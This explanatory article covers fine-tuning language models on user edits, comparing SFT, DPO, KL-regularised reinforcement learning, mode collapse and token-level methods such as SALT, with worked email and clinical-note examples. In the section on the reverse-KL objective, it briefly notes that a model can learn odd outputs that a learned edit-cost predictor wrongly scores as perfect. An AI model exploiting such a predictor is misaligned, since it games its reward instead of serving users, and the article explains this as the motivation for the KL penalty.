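# Learning from user edits to align language models, and the role of reverse KL divergence

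## What is a user edit, and what can a model learn from it?

Learning from user edits means training a language model on the corrections people make to its drafts. People use language models to draft emails, summaries, clinical notes and code, and they often correct the drafts before using them. Software that saves both versions records what the model wrote and what the person used instead. Researchers have tried several ways of using these records to improve the model. Many include a penalty, the reverse KL divergence, that keeps the trained model close to the original.

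Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell a colleague, Priya, that the budget review has moved to Thursday. The assistant drafts: "Dear Priya, I hope you are well. The budget review has moved to Thursday." The user changes this to "Hi Priya, the budget review has moved to Thursday at noon" and sends it.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write such an event as a triple (x, y, y′). The context x is the user's request plus whatever the application supplies, such as the open document or the user's calendar. The model's draft is y, and the edited version is y′. If the user leaves the draft alone, y′ = y, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit. A training set is a list of these triples.

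### Policies, fine-tuning and paid comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. We can therefore treat the model as a rule that assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x) in context x. The literature on edits calls such a rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

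The reference model, π_ref, is the model before any training on edits. In Misra and colleagues' setup, it also wrote the drafts. They model the user as a probability distribution, q(y′ | x, y), because a person who saw the same draft twice might edit it differently.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. Developers collect contexts x, each with a target response, then adjust the model's parameters to maximize the average of log π(target | x), so the model learns to imitate the targets.

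Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions, usually with SFT. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty with weight β keeps it close to its starting point. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT largely followed, on about 10,000 examples in the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third. Comparison data is expensive because developers normally hire annotators to produce it.

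### Three signals in one correction

The email to Priya can feed both of these kinds of training, and one more.

Taken by itself, y′ is a demonstration. A developer can pair it with x and run SFT without using the draft, as if someone had written y′ from scratch.

Together, y and y′ make a preference pair, because the user replaced y with y′ and so presumably thinks y′ is better. The pair has the same form as an annotator's choice, so it can be used to train a reward model, or be used directly in a method that doesn't need one, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This assumes less than SFT does, because y′ only has to be better than y, not good in itself. Someone in a hurry might add the time but leave the stiff greeting, and a model trained to imitate that email would learn the stiff greeting too. Misra and colleagues give this as their reason for considering preferences.

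The third signal is the cost, which is the amount of editing the draft needed. It is a label on the draft y alone, so a high cost shows that the draft was poor but not what a better one would have looked like. A developer can still train a model to predict the cost of new drafts, then use reinforcement learning to lower the predicted cost. Misra and colleagues also judge success by cost, since they want an assistant whose users have less to fix. Which signal works best depends on the user and the data, and they have developed a formal theory of when each one does.

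### Counting the changes

The usual measure of cost is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, count it in tokens. Words are easier to follow by hand. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the email needs:

- one substitution ("Dear" becomes "Hi"),
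- five deletions ("I hope you are well"),
- two insertions ("at noon").

That makes 8, the minimum possible. The draft has 14 words, so the distance divided by draft length is 8/14, or about 0.57.

Misra and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the draft in their experiments, so the result can exceed 1. If the draft is "Review moved" and the user expands it to "The budget review has moved to Thursday", the five insertions divided by the two words in the draft give 2.5. Gao and colleagues use the raw count as their main measure. Because one very long edit can dominate a raw total, they also report a version divided by the length of the longer text, which never exceeds 1. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital pilot of an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and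 drafts the note. The study relied on a vendor's figure that divides by the length of the finished note.

| Distance divided by | Email to Priya | Two-word draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft length (Misra and colleagues) | 8/14 = 0.57 | 5/2 = 2.50 |
| Longer text (Gao and colleagues) | 8/14 = 0.57 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Final length (Taylor and colleagues) | 8/11 = 0.73 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

So "the share of the draft that users changed" can differ a good deal between studies for identical edits.

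A bigger problem is that edit distance measures how much the user types, not how much the edit matters. In the email, removing a pleasantry adds five to the distance and supplying the missing time adds two, though only the missing time could make Priya miss the meeting. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, partly by correcting a model's drafts. One surgeon cut a sentence about drowsiness because patients didn't need it. Another rewrote a sentence that told patients no needle goes into the eye, so that it said one does. Each surgeon changed a single sentence, and a word count doesn't show that only the second corrected a medical error.

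One alternative is to count shared content. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) splits a clinician's reply into sentences and uses a fine-tuned judge model to check which of them the draft already covers. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the draft that could stay and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Rewording should therefore lower the score only a little as long as the content stays the same. However, the measure is only as good as the judge model, whereas anyone can recompute a Levenshtein distance and get the same number.

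### How edits differ from paid comparisons

People edit because they need the result. Gao and colleagues note in their conference slides that users rarely compare responses side by side in ordinary use, because an assistant shows one response and the user gets on with the job. Edits cost the developer nothing extra and accumulate as people use the assistant. Misra and colleagues assume that these edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in their own work, though evidence from doctors casts some doubt on this. Unlike a hired annotator, who knows what the labels are for, someone fixing an email may have no idea that the fix will train a model. Gao and colleagues urge developers to ask users' permission first and to let them withdraw it at any time.

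An edit also shows which part of a draft the user wanted to change. When an annotator chooses between two emails, a developer learns which email is better overall, but has to guess whether the greeting, the length or the missing time decided it. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with finished text in 200 clinical notes and found 1,804 word-level changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Many were small and exact. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (an epilepsy drug, taken twice a day). Other edits changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" and "due to" to "likely due to". When the researchers grouped neighbouring changes and coded them by subject, 40% of the groups involved a test, procedure or lab order, and only about 7% involved tone or the degree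 of certainty.

Knowing where a user changed the text doesn't tell us why. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic edit as the smallest change that comes from a single intention. By that definition, the eight word-level operations in the email are perhaps two atomic edits, one making the message less formal (a new greeting, no pleasantry) and one adding a time. They are three if the user had separate reasons for changing the greeting and cutting the pleasantry. We can't tell which from the text alone. The time also wasn't in the request, so the model could not have known it, and training on such an edit can mislead the model.

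Finally, the model writes only y, which a person then edits into y′, whereas in ordinary RLHF developers usually sample both responses independently from the reference model. With edits, the two texts therefore tend to share most of their words, and y′ may contain phrases that the model would almost never have produced. Misra and colleagues stress that this difference changes both the mathematics and the practical results, even when the training algorithm is the same.

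### When the user changes nothing

An empty edit, where the user leaves the draft unchanged, looks like approval. Its edit distance is zero, and SFT trains the model to imitate the draft. But an empty edit gives no preference pair, because the original and edited texts are identical.

In simulations, a model can safely read an empty edit as approval. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the user. It first checked whether a draft met a hidden list of preferences, then edited the draft only if it did not. They added the check because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit directly. An empty edit from this simulated user therefore means that the draft passed. But a draft may pass because the assistant has already learned what the user likes. A model asked to explain an empty or nearly empty edit will wrongly conclude that the user has no preference. Gao and colleagues avoid this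 by keeping the preference that produced the successful draft.

Real users leave drafts alone for other reasons. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. One surgeon did not edit a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but explained that the draft was "not completely wrong". A model trained on this empty edit would learn to recommend one week, even though the surgeon only found that advice tolerable.

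Others may miss the error. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors or harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. According to another summary of the experiment, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error and only one dealt with all four. This was a simulation, so physicians may be more careful with real patients. But empty edits are also common in practice. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues ran, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe drafted them. Some of those notes probably contained errors, because when physicians in the same pilot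 assessed 356 drafts, they found an accidental omission in 18% and invented content in 11.5%.

### What most users want, and what one user wants

A developer who collects edits has to decide whose preferences the model should learn. Triples from many people are usually used to train a model that drafts better for everyone, while triples from one person or team are used to personalize it. The formal setup of Misra and colleagues covers both aims, and the algorithms needn't change, but an edit that is useful for one aim can be noise for the other. If the user always writes "Hi" and half the office writes "Dear", a model personalized to that user should learn the greeting in the email to Priya, but a model for the whole office should ignore it.

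People differ a lot in how much they edit. In the pilot run by Taylor and colleagues, physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the scribe's words on average. Some of that variation may come from specialty rather than personal taste. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes. Some preferences may therefore be shared by a group, such as a specialty, rather than held by one person or by everyone.

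Jeong and colleagues use this distinction to sort edits into global and personal ones. A global edit reflects what clinicians in general would want, such as restoring a diagnosis that the draft left out. A personal edit reflects local habit, such as whether to use bullet points or prose, whether to abbreviate terms, and how to order a patient's problems. Most personal edits concern style, but the boundary is blurry. How much a doctor condenses a note, or how firmly they state a diagnosis, can also be a habit, even though it changes the clinical content.

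Learning from a single user's edits is difficult because one person produces far fewer edits than a whole user base, and may want an informal tone with family and a formal one with colleagues. Training a separate model for every user is expensive, and Gao and colleagues worry that it could also invalidate the safety testing done before release. Their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It uses a language model to infer a short written description of what the user seems to like, such as "bullet points, brief", from past edits in similar contexts, and adds that description to the prompt for the next draft. The user can read and correct the description.

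## What does the reverse-KL objective ask for, and which model satisfies it?

A developer who trains a model to write drafts that are predicted to need less editing also has to limit how far it moves from the reference model. The predictor learned from the reference model's drafts, so it is only reliable on similar text. Without a limit, the model can learn to write odd emails that the predictor wrongly scores as needing no edits. The usual limit is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

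### Two directions of KL

Suppose the assistant can answer the request about the budget review with one of three emails. The stiff email begins "Dear Priya, I hope you are well", the plain email keeps "Dear Priya" but drops the pleasantry, and the brief email begins "Hi Priya". The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For two distributions p and q over the possible responses, the KL divergence is

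KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y and the logarithm is natural. In words, draw responses from p and average the log of how many times more probable they are under p than under q. The result is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

The reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), averages over the trained model's responses, so it heavily penalizes responses the reference model would never write. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalizes dropping them. Suppose the reference model writes the brief email 10% of the time, but the trained model never does. It writes the stiff one 70% of the time and the plain one 30%. The reverse KL is only 0.11, but the forward KL is infinite because the trained model has dropped an email the reference model still writes. If the trained model instead keeps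 all three emails but occasionally writes a fourth that the reference model never would, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is finite.

Reverse KL is also convenient to estimate during reinforcement learning. The model is already generating responses, so a developer can estimate the penalty by comparing each response's log-probability under the two models.

### From the objective to its solution

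For a context x, the developer looks for the policy π that minimises

E[c(x, y)] + β KL(π || π_ref),

where c(x, y) is the expected cost of editing y and the average E is over responses from π. Papers on RLHF usually maximise a reward r, and setting r = −c turns one problem into the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Later work disputes the claim about collapse.

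Their appendix also derives the solution, which earlier researchers had already found:

1. Both terms are averages over π, so we can write them as one sum: Σ π(y | x) [c(x, y) + β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].
2. Dividing by β doesn't change which policy is best. The bracket becomes log (π / π_ref) + c/β.
3. Since c/β equals −log exp(−c/β), the bracket is a single logarithm, log [π / (π_ref exp(−c/β))].
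4. The denominator looks like a probability distribution but doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), and define π* = π_ref exp(−c/β) / Z(x), which does. The whole expression is now KL(π || π*) − log Z(x).
5. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*.

Written out in full,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

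The model that minimises this objective is the reference model with each response's probability reduced according to its cost, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Step 4 also shows that minimising this objective means minimising a reverse KL to π*. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) treats alignment in general this way, as choosing a target distribution and then choosing how to approximate it.

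Suppose the three emails cost 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 edits per word on average.

| | Stiff | Plain | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reference × exp(−cost/1) | 0.270 | 0.201 | 0.090 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Reference × exp(−cost/0.2) | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

With β = 1, the model barely changes. Its expected cost falls from 0.61 to 0.54, and its reverse KL from the reference is 0.03. With β = 0.2, the expected cost falls to 0.28, the reverse KL rises to 0.80, and the brief email becomes the most likely one.

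The effect of β depends on the unit of cost, because the formula uses only the ratio c/β. If a developer switched from edits per word to a raw count of edits, the costs of a 14-word draft would grow fourteenfold, and β = 1 would have the same effect as β of about 0.07 had before. Two studies that both report β = 0.1 may therefore apply penalties of very different strength.

### What the reference never writes

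The formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so a response with probability zero stays at zero, however little editing it needs and whatever the value of β. This is a drawback for learning from edits, because users often write things the model would not. The email the user sent, which said "at noon", needs no edits, but the optimal policy will never produce it if the reference model gives it probability zero.

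Real language models give every string of tokens some positive probability, as Rafailov and colleagues assume in their main theorem, but in practice this helps very little. If the "at noon" email has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a cost of zero, the best policy with β = 0.2 writes it about nine times in a trillion. To make it as likely as the brief email, the developer would have to lower β to about 0.004. At that setting, an error of 0.01 in the predicted cost changes the odds between two responses about twelvefold. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the model learns from responses it samples and would almost certainly never sample this one.

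### How DPO skips the cost

An edit comes with a pair of texts, and a developer may prefer to learn from the pair than to trust a measured cost. That takes some assumption about how costs show up in choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In terms of cost, it gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(−c₁) / [exp(−c₁) + exp(−c₂)] = σ(c₂ − c₁),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A person choosing between the brief and stiff emails, whose costs differ by 0.7, would pick the brief one 67% of the time. Whether someone who rewrites a draft behaves like someone choosing between two finished emails is a separate question.

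Ordinary RLHF uses this formula to fit a reward model, then runs reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the closed-form solution makes both stages unnecessary. Taking logarithms and solving for the cost gives

c(x, y) = −β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two costs in the same context, so Z(x) cancels:

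P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

In the email example, the log ratio under the β = 0.2 policy is 1.69 for the brief email and −1.81 for the stiff one. The difference is 3.5, and multiplying it by 0.2 recovers the original cost difference of 0.7.

To get a training method, replace the unknown π* with the model π and make the observed choices as probable as possible. With the edited text y′ as the winner and the draft y as the loser, the DPO loss for one edit is

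−log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

Each update raises the log-probability of y′ and lowers that of y, with a larger weight the worse the model orders the pair. At the start, π equals π_ref, so every pair has a weight of one half. A pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to order it correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO is appealing largely because it needs no sampling during training.

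Because of this cancellation, adding the same amount to the cost of every response in a context leaves the loss unchanged, so DPO can learn that one email is better than another but not that both are bad. The loss can also fall while the draft and its edited version both become less likely, provided the draft's probability falls faster. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, saw this happen with a small model (1.4 billion parameters) on one dataset. The lost probability went to other responses. With a larger model and a different dataset, they found that the preferred responses did become more likely, and they think one reason is that the two responses in each pair were more distinct. A draft and its edited version, by contrast, usually share most of their words.

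### SFT aims at a different model

Supervised fine-tuning on edits uses neither the cost nor β. With q for the user's editing behaviour, as before, the distribution of the edited texts it trains on is

p_edit(y′ | x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y),

summing over drafts y. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y′ | x) over these texts. That average equals KL(p_edit || π) plus the entropy of p_edit, a measure of how varied the edited texts are. Training can't change the entropy, so SFT minimises the forward KL to p_edit, and with enough data and a flexible enough model it ends at p_edit itself.

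If the user adds "at noon" to half of all drafts, the ideal SFT model writes "at noon" in half of its emails, even if the reference model never did. In that case, the reverse-KL objective keeps the probability of "at noon" at zero. So SFT can teach a model words it would not have used. This helps when the user supplies the right name for a product, but hurts when the user supplies a time the model could not have known.

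### Does reverse KL make a model less varied?

Many researchers describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mode-covering". A mode here is a cluster of likely responses, such as informal emails or formal ones. On this view, minimising reverse KL picks one cluster and drops the rest, while minimising forward KL keeps them all.

The textbook example behind this fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, which it can't match exactly. Forward KL is very large if the curve misses a peak, so the best curve stretches across both peaks and the valley between them. Reverse KL only counts places where the curve itself has mass, so the best curve sits on one peak and ignores the other. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this example, then repeats it with a model that can assign any probability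 to any outcome. Minimizing either direction of KL then recovers both peaks. The two directions gave different results for the bell curve because it can have only one peak, and a large language model is much more flexible.

Tajwar and colleagues had already made a case that the direction matters even for a flexible model, because developers usually stop training before it converges. They compared one step of gradient descent in each direction for a model with a separate adjustable score for each response. With p for the model's current distribution and q for the target, a forward-KL step changes a response's score in proportion to

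q(y) − p(y),

and a reverse-KL step changes it in proportion to

p(y) [log (q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p || q)].

The factor p(y) at the front causes the difference. Suppose a developer starts from the reference model and trains toward the β = 0.2 policy in the table. The first forward-KL step changes the scores of the stiff, plain and brief emails by −0.50, +0.06 and +0.44 (times the learning rate). The first reverse-KL step changes them by −0.57, +0.32 and +0.25. The target favours the brief email, but reverse KL initially raises the plain email's score more because the model already writes it three times as often as the brief one. If training stopped early, the model might look as though it had settled on the plain email. With enough training, both directions reach the same policy.

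Tajwar and colleagues count this speed as an advantage. They show that reinforcement learning on the model's own responses minimises a regularised reverse KL to the optimal policy, while imitating good responses from a fixed dataset minimises a forward KL. They argue that methods like DPO are also mode-seeking because they lower the probability of rejected responses. In one experiment, the reward favoured short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and DPO clearly beat plain imitation of the preferred responses. The two did about equally well when the reference model already often wrote responses of the best length. On two larger preference datasets, DPO again improved more over the reference model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the KL direction, because DPO also trains on the rejected responses and imitation doesn't.

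The labels are also a poor guide to forgetting. Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's old abilities better than SFT, even though the labels suggest the opposite because SFT covers everything in its target. Lambert explains that the target in SFT is the new task, and training the model to cover all of it can pull probability away from what the model did before. Reinforcement learning only needs to put probability on some high-reward region, so it can shift one part of the model's behaviour toward the new task and leave the older part unchanged.

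### The target can be narrow from the start

GX-Chen and colleagues examine the target itself rather than how a model approaches it. If π* puts nearly all its probability on one response, a perfectly trained model will produce almost no variety, whichever algorithm is used.

The ratio between two responses' probabilities under π* shows when this happens, because Z(x) cancels again:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (c₂ − c₁)/β.

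Small differences in cost become enormous differences in probability when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their costs differ by 0.1, π* makes the lower-cost one e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times more likely than the other. A KL penalty therefore protects variety only if β is large enough compared with the differences in cost.

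When the better of two responses is also the rarer one under the reference model, π* makes them equally likely at exactly one value of β, which is the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. Among the emails, the stiff one is most likely when β is above 0.58, the plain one when β is between 0.27 and 0.58, and the brief one when β is below 0.27. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good answers. It predicted that the more likely answer would change at β ≈ 0.13, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

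Two responses with equal costs have the same probability ratio under the optimal policy as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If a user would send either of two emails without changes, and the reference model writes one of them fifteen times as often as the other, the optimal policy will too. This holds even if the model samples both emails many times, so it isn't a failure of exploration.

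Swapping in a forward-KL penalty, β KL(π_ref || π), might seem the obvious cure. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to another formula,

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ + c(y)),

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three emails, the two penalties give these optimal policies (stiff, plain, brief):

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
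|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.10, 0.36, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |

At β = 0.2, the forward penalty puts more probability on the single best email than the reverse penalty does, even though forward KL is supposed to cover all the options. At β = 0.02, it gives slightly more varied output, though both have nearly collapsed onto one email. Training with the forward penalty doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so intuitions about forward KL don't carry over to it.

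GX-Chen and colleagues then tested whether real models collapse. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. This only partly fits the theory. With equal rewards, π* keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled on 2 can't have reached its optimum. The training process must have contributed to the collapse too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, and argues that insufficient exploration or weak regularisation doesn't fully explain it.

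### A remedy, and what it costs

If the target is the problem, one option is to change it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for good responses and picks the good response that the reference model writes most often as the anchor. MARA then adjusts the reward of every other good response so that it is as likely as the anchor under the new target. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

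With β = 0.2 and a threshold that admits any email with an edit cost of 0.4 or less, the plain email is the anchor. MARA raises the brief email's edit cost from 0.10 to 0.18, and the optimal policy's probabilities become 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. The two good emails are now equally likely, but the expected edit cost has risen from 0.28 to 0.32 because MARA does not account for how much better the brief email is. This is worse for someone who wants one email with as little to fix as possible, but it may be better for someone who wants several suggestions to choose from.

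In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still got full reward. The results on harder tasks are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat and scored it with a reward model not used in training. Two standard algorithms scored 1.32 and 1.28, while MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one. Standard errors were around 0.1, so even MARA's larger lead is only about two standard errors of the difference. MARA's answers were more varied in wording than those of the standard algorithms, but no more varied on a measure of meaning, where the untrained model scored highest. In a drug-design task, MARA found roughly 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the baseline.

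### Where the disagreement stands

Other researchers still think the choice of divergence matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has relied too much on reverse KL, and that a different divergence can preserve more variety. Training a model on problems whose answers a program can check often makes it more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to find at least one correct answer across many attempts, which suggests that it has lost alternative approaches.

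*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more careful version of the bell-curve argument. When each answer is either right or wrong, a natural target is the reference model restricted to right answers. If the model can't match its target exactly, the standard reverse-KL objective favours concentrating on answers that are very likely to be right over covering all the right ones. Reverse KL to the restricted target can't be used directly, because it is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer. Forward KL to that target is finite and would reward coverage, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that it requires samples from the target, which are generally unavailable.

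Variety in a model's outputs isn't always useful, either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one in an experiment on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept the outputs too random.

Some of this conflict comes from using "forward KL" for two different things. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL *penalty toward the reference* needn't produce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends a forward KL *to the target*, which has a different optimum, so both can be right. The remaining disagreement is about whether real language models are flexible enough, and trained for long enough, to reach their targets. If they are, the direction of the distance to the target hardly matters, and the developer should worry about β and the costs. Otherwise, the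 old intuition that direction matters still partly holds. The collapsed runs in the 1-or-2 task suggest that models don't always reach their targets, even when the task is trivial.

### Is "reward plus penalty" the right objective at all?

Yun, Kim and colleagues question the objective itself in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), later retitled *Beyond RLHF*. In statistics, a penalty toward a starting guess normally fades as data accumulates, because the data eventually provides enough information without it. If β shrinks to zero here, the optimal policy always gives the single response that needs the least editing, as in the last row of the table, and having only one possible answer per prompt is undesirable in a language model. If β stays fixed, the model remains tied to the reference however much data arrives. They argue earlier proofs that RLHF converges don't settle the matter,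 because those proofs show convergence to the optimum of the RLHF objective without showing that this optimum is worth reaching.

They start instead by supposing that an ideal language model π° exists, and that people tend to prefer the responses it would produce more often:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π°(y₁ | x)^γ / [π°(y₁ | x)^γ + π°(y₂ | x)^γ].

This is Bradley–Terry with γ log π° as the reward, where γ controls how sharply preferences follow the ideal model's probabilities. The task is now to estimate π° from comparisons. Yun and colleagues derive three ways of doing so. One resembles DPO without the reference model inside the loss, plus an explicit KL penalty. Another first trains a reward model and then teaches the language model to reproduce its preference probabilities. The last minimises the reverse KL to π°, which in terms of cost means minimising

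E[c(x, y)] − γ H(π) + β KL(π || π_ref),

where H is entropy. Ordinary RLHF is the case γ = 0. With the entropy term included, the same steps as before give an optimum proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ)) exp(−c/(β+γ)). As β shrinks to zero, this tends to exp(−c/γ), which still spreads probability over several responses. A developer can therefore let the penalty fade without ending up with a one-answer model.

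But the formula then no longer includes the reference model. Any two strings with the same cost get the same probability, so the cost function alone has to rule out the vast number of strings that aren't sensible emails. No one has a cost function that good. Yun and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their proofs but keep it in practice.

Those proofs show that the error of all three methods, measured as a forward KL from π° to the trained model, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The bound can be tighter for the reverse-KL method than for the DPO-like one, because only the reward model is trained on the fixed set of comparisons. Yun and colleagues offer this as a reason why RLHF often beats DPO. The proofs assume that π° is among the models that training could produce, that the comparison data covers the relevant responses well enough, and that both responses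 in a pair are drawn independently from the same model. User edits violate the last assumption, because the user writes one text by altering the other.

The experiments generally favour the new methods. On summarising Reddit posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the output to human-written summaries 84.0% of the time with the entropy term and 82.0% without it, with a standard deviation of about one point across three runs. The DPO-like method had a win rate of 59.0%, against 55.6% for DPO, and stayed much closer to the reference model, with a KL of 24 against 54. The KL gap reflects a weakness in DPO that isn't obvious from the derivation. DPO's loss contains the reference model but never measures the KL on the model's own outputs, so the model can drift toward responses that the reference would never produce. On a standard chat benchmark that corrects for length, the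 DPO-like method's win rate was 53.2%, against 44.7% for DPO, though on another benchmark the two were nearly equal. Yun and colleagues didn't test the entropy term on chat, so the evidence that it improves on ordinary RLHF comes from the summaries and from a toy problem built on their own assumptions.

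## Which words does an edit reward, and which does it penalise?

An AI scribe drafts "chest pain" for a patient's note, and the doctor changes it to "Denies chest pain". The added word reverses the meaning, but SFT on the edited note gives all three words the same weight. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) takes this example from notes that physicians had corrected at work. On average, only 6.17% of the tokens in the edited summaries differed from the draft, so about 94% of the text SFT imitates is the model's own. This unchanged text affects training less than its share suggests, because a word the model already expects contributes little to the update. SFT also ignores the words the user removed.

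### How SALT sorts the words

Yao and colleagues' method, Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), first aligns the original text and its edited version with an algorithm that biologists use to compare proteins. The algorithm pairs matching words and marks the rest as inserted, deleted or substituted.

In their example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The algorithm matches "patient" and "aspirin", so it treats "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added.

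The model then trains on both texts. Kept and added words get the ordinary SFT loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the word after the words before it. Removed words get the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which dates from 2019. With equal weights, the loss for one edit is

L = −Σ_kept log p(y_t) − Σ_removed log(1 − p(y_t)) − Σ_all log p(y′_t),

where the first two sums run over the draft y and the last over the edited version y′. (One equation in the paper puts the unlikelihood loss on added words too, which contradicts the description around it.)

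The loss on a removed word is 2.30 if the model still gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. The downward push on the word's score is proportional to that probability, so it shrinks as the word becomes less likely. Flipping the sign of the SFT loss would instead push harder as the word became less likely, and would never stop.

For the email to Priya, SALT penalises "Dear" and "I hope you are well", rewards "Hi" and "at noon", and reinforces the words the user kept. SFT doesn't train the model on what should follow "Dear Priya", so a model that opens that way again may still add the pleasantry. SALT penalises the pleasantry in that position. If the user changes nothing, SALT only reinforces the draft.

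### Imitation edits and replay

The SALT loss contains no reference model and no β, so nothing in it holds the model near its starting point. Training on a small set of edits can then damage what the model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training examples into the new ones. Yao and colleagues used one old example for every two new ones.

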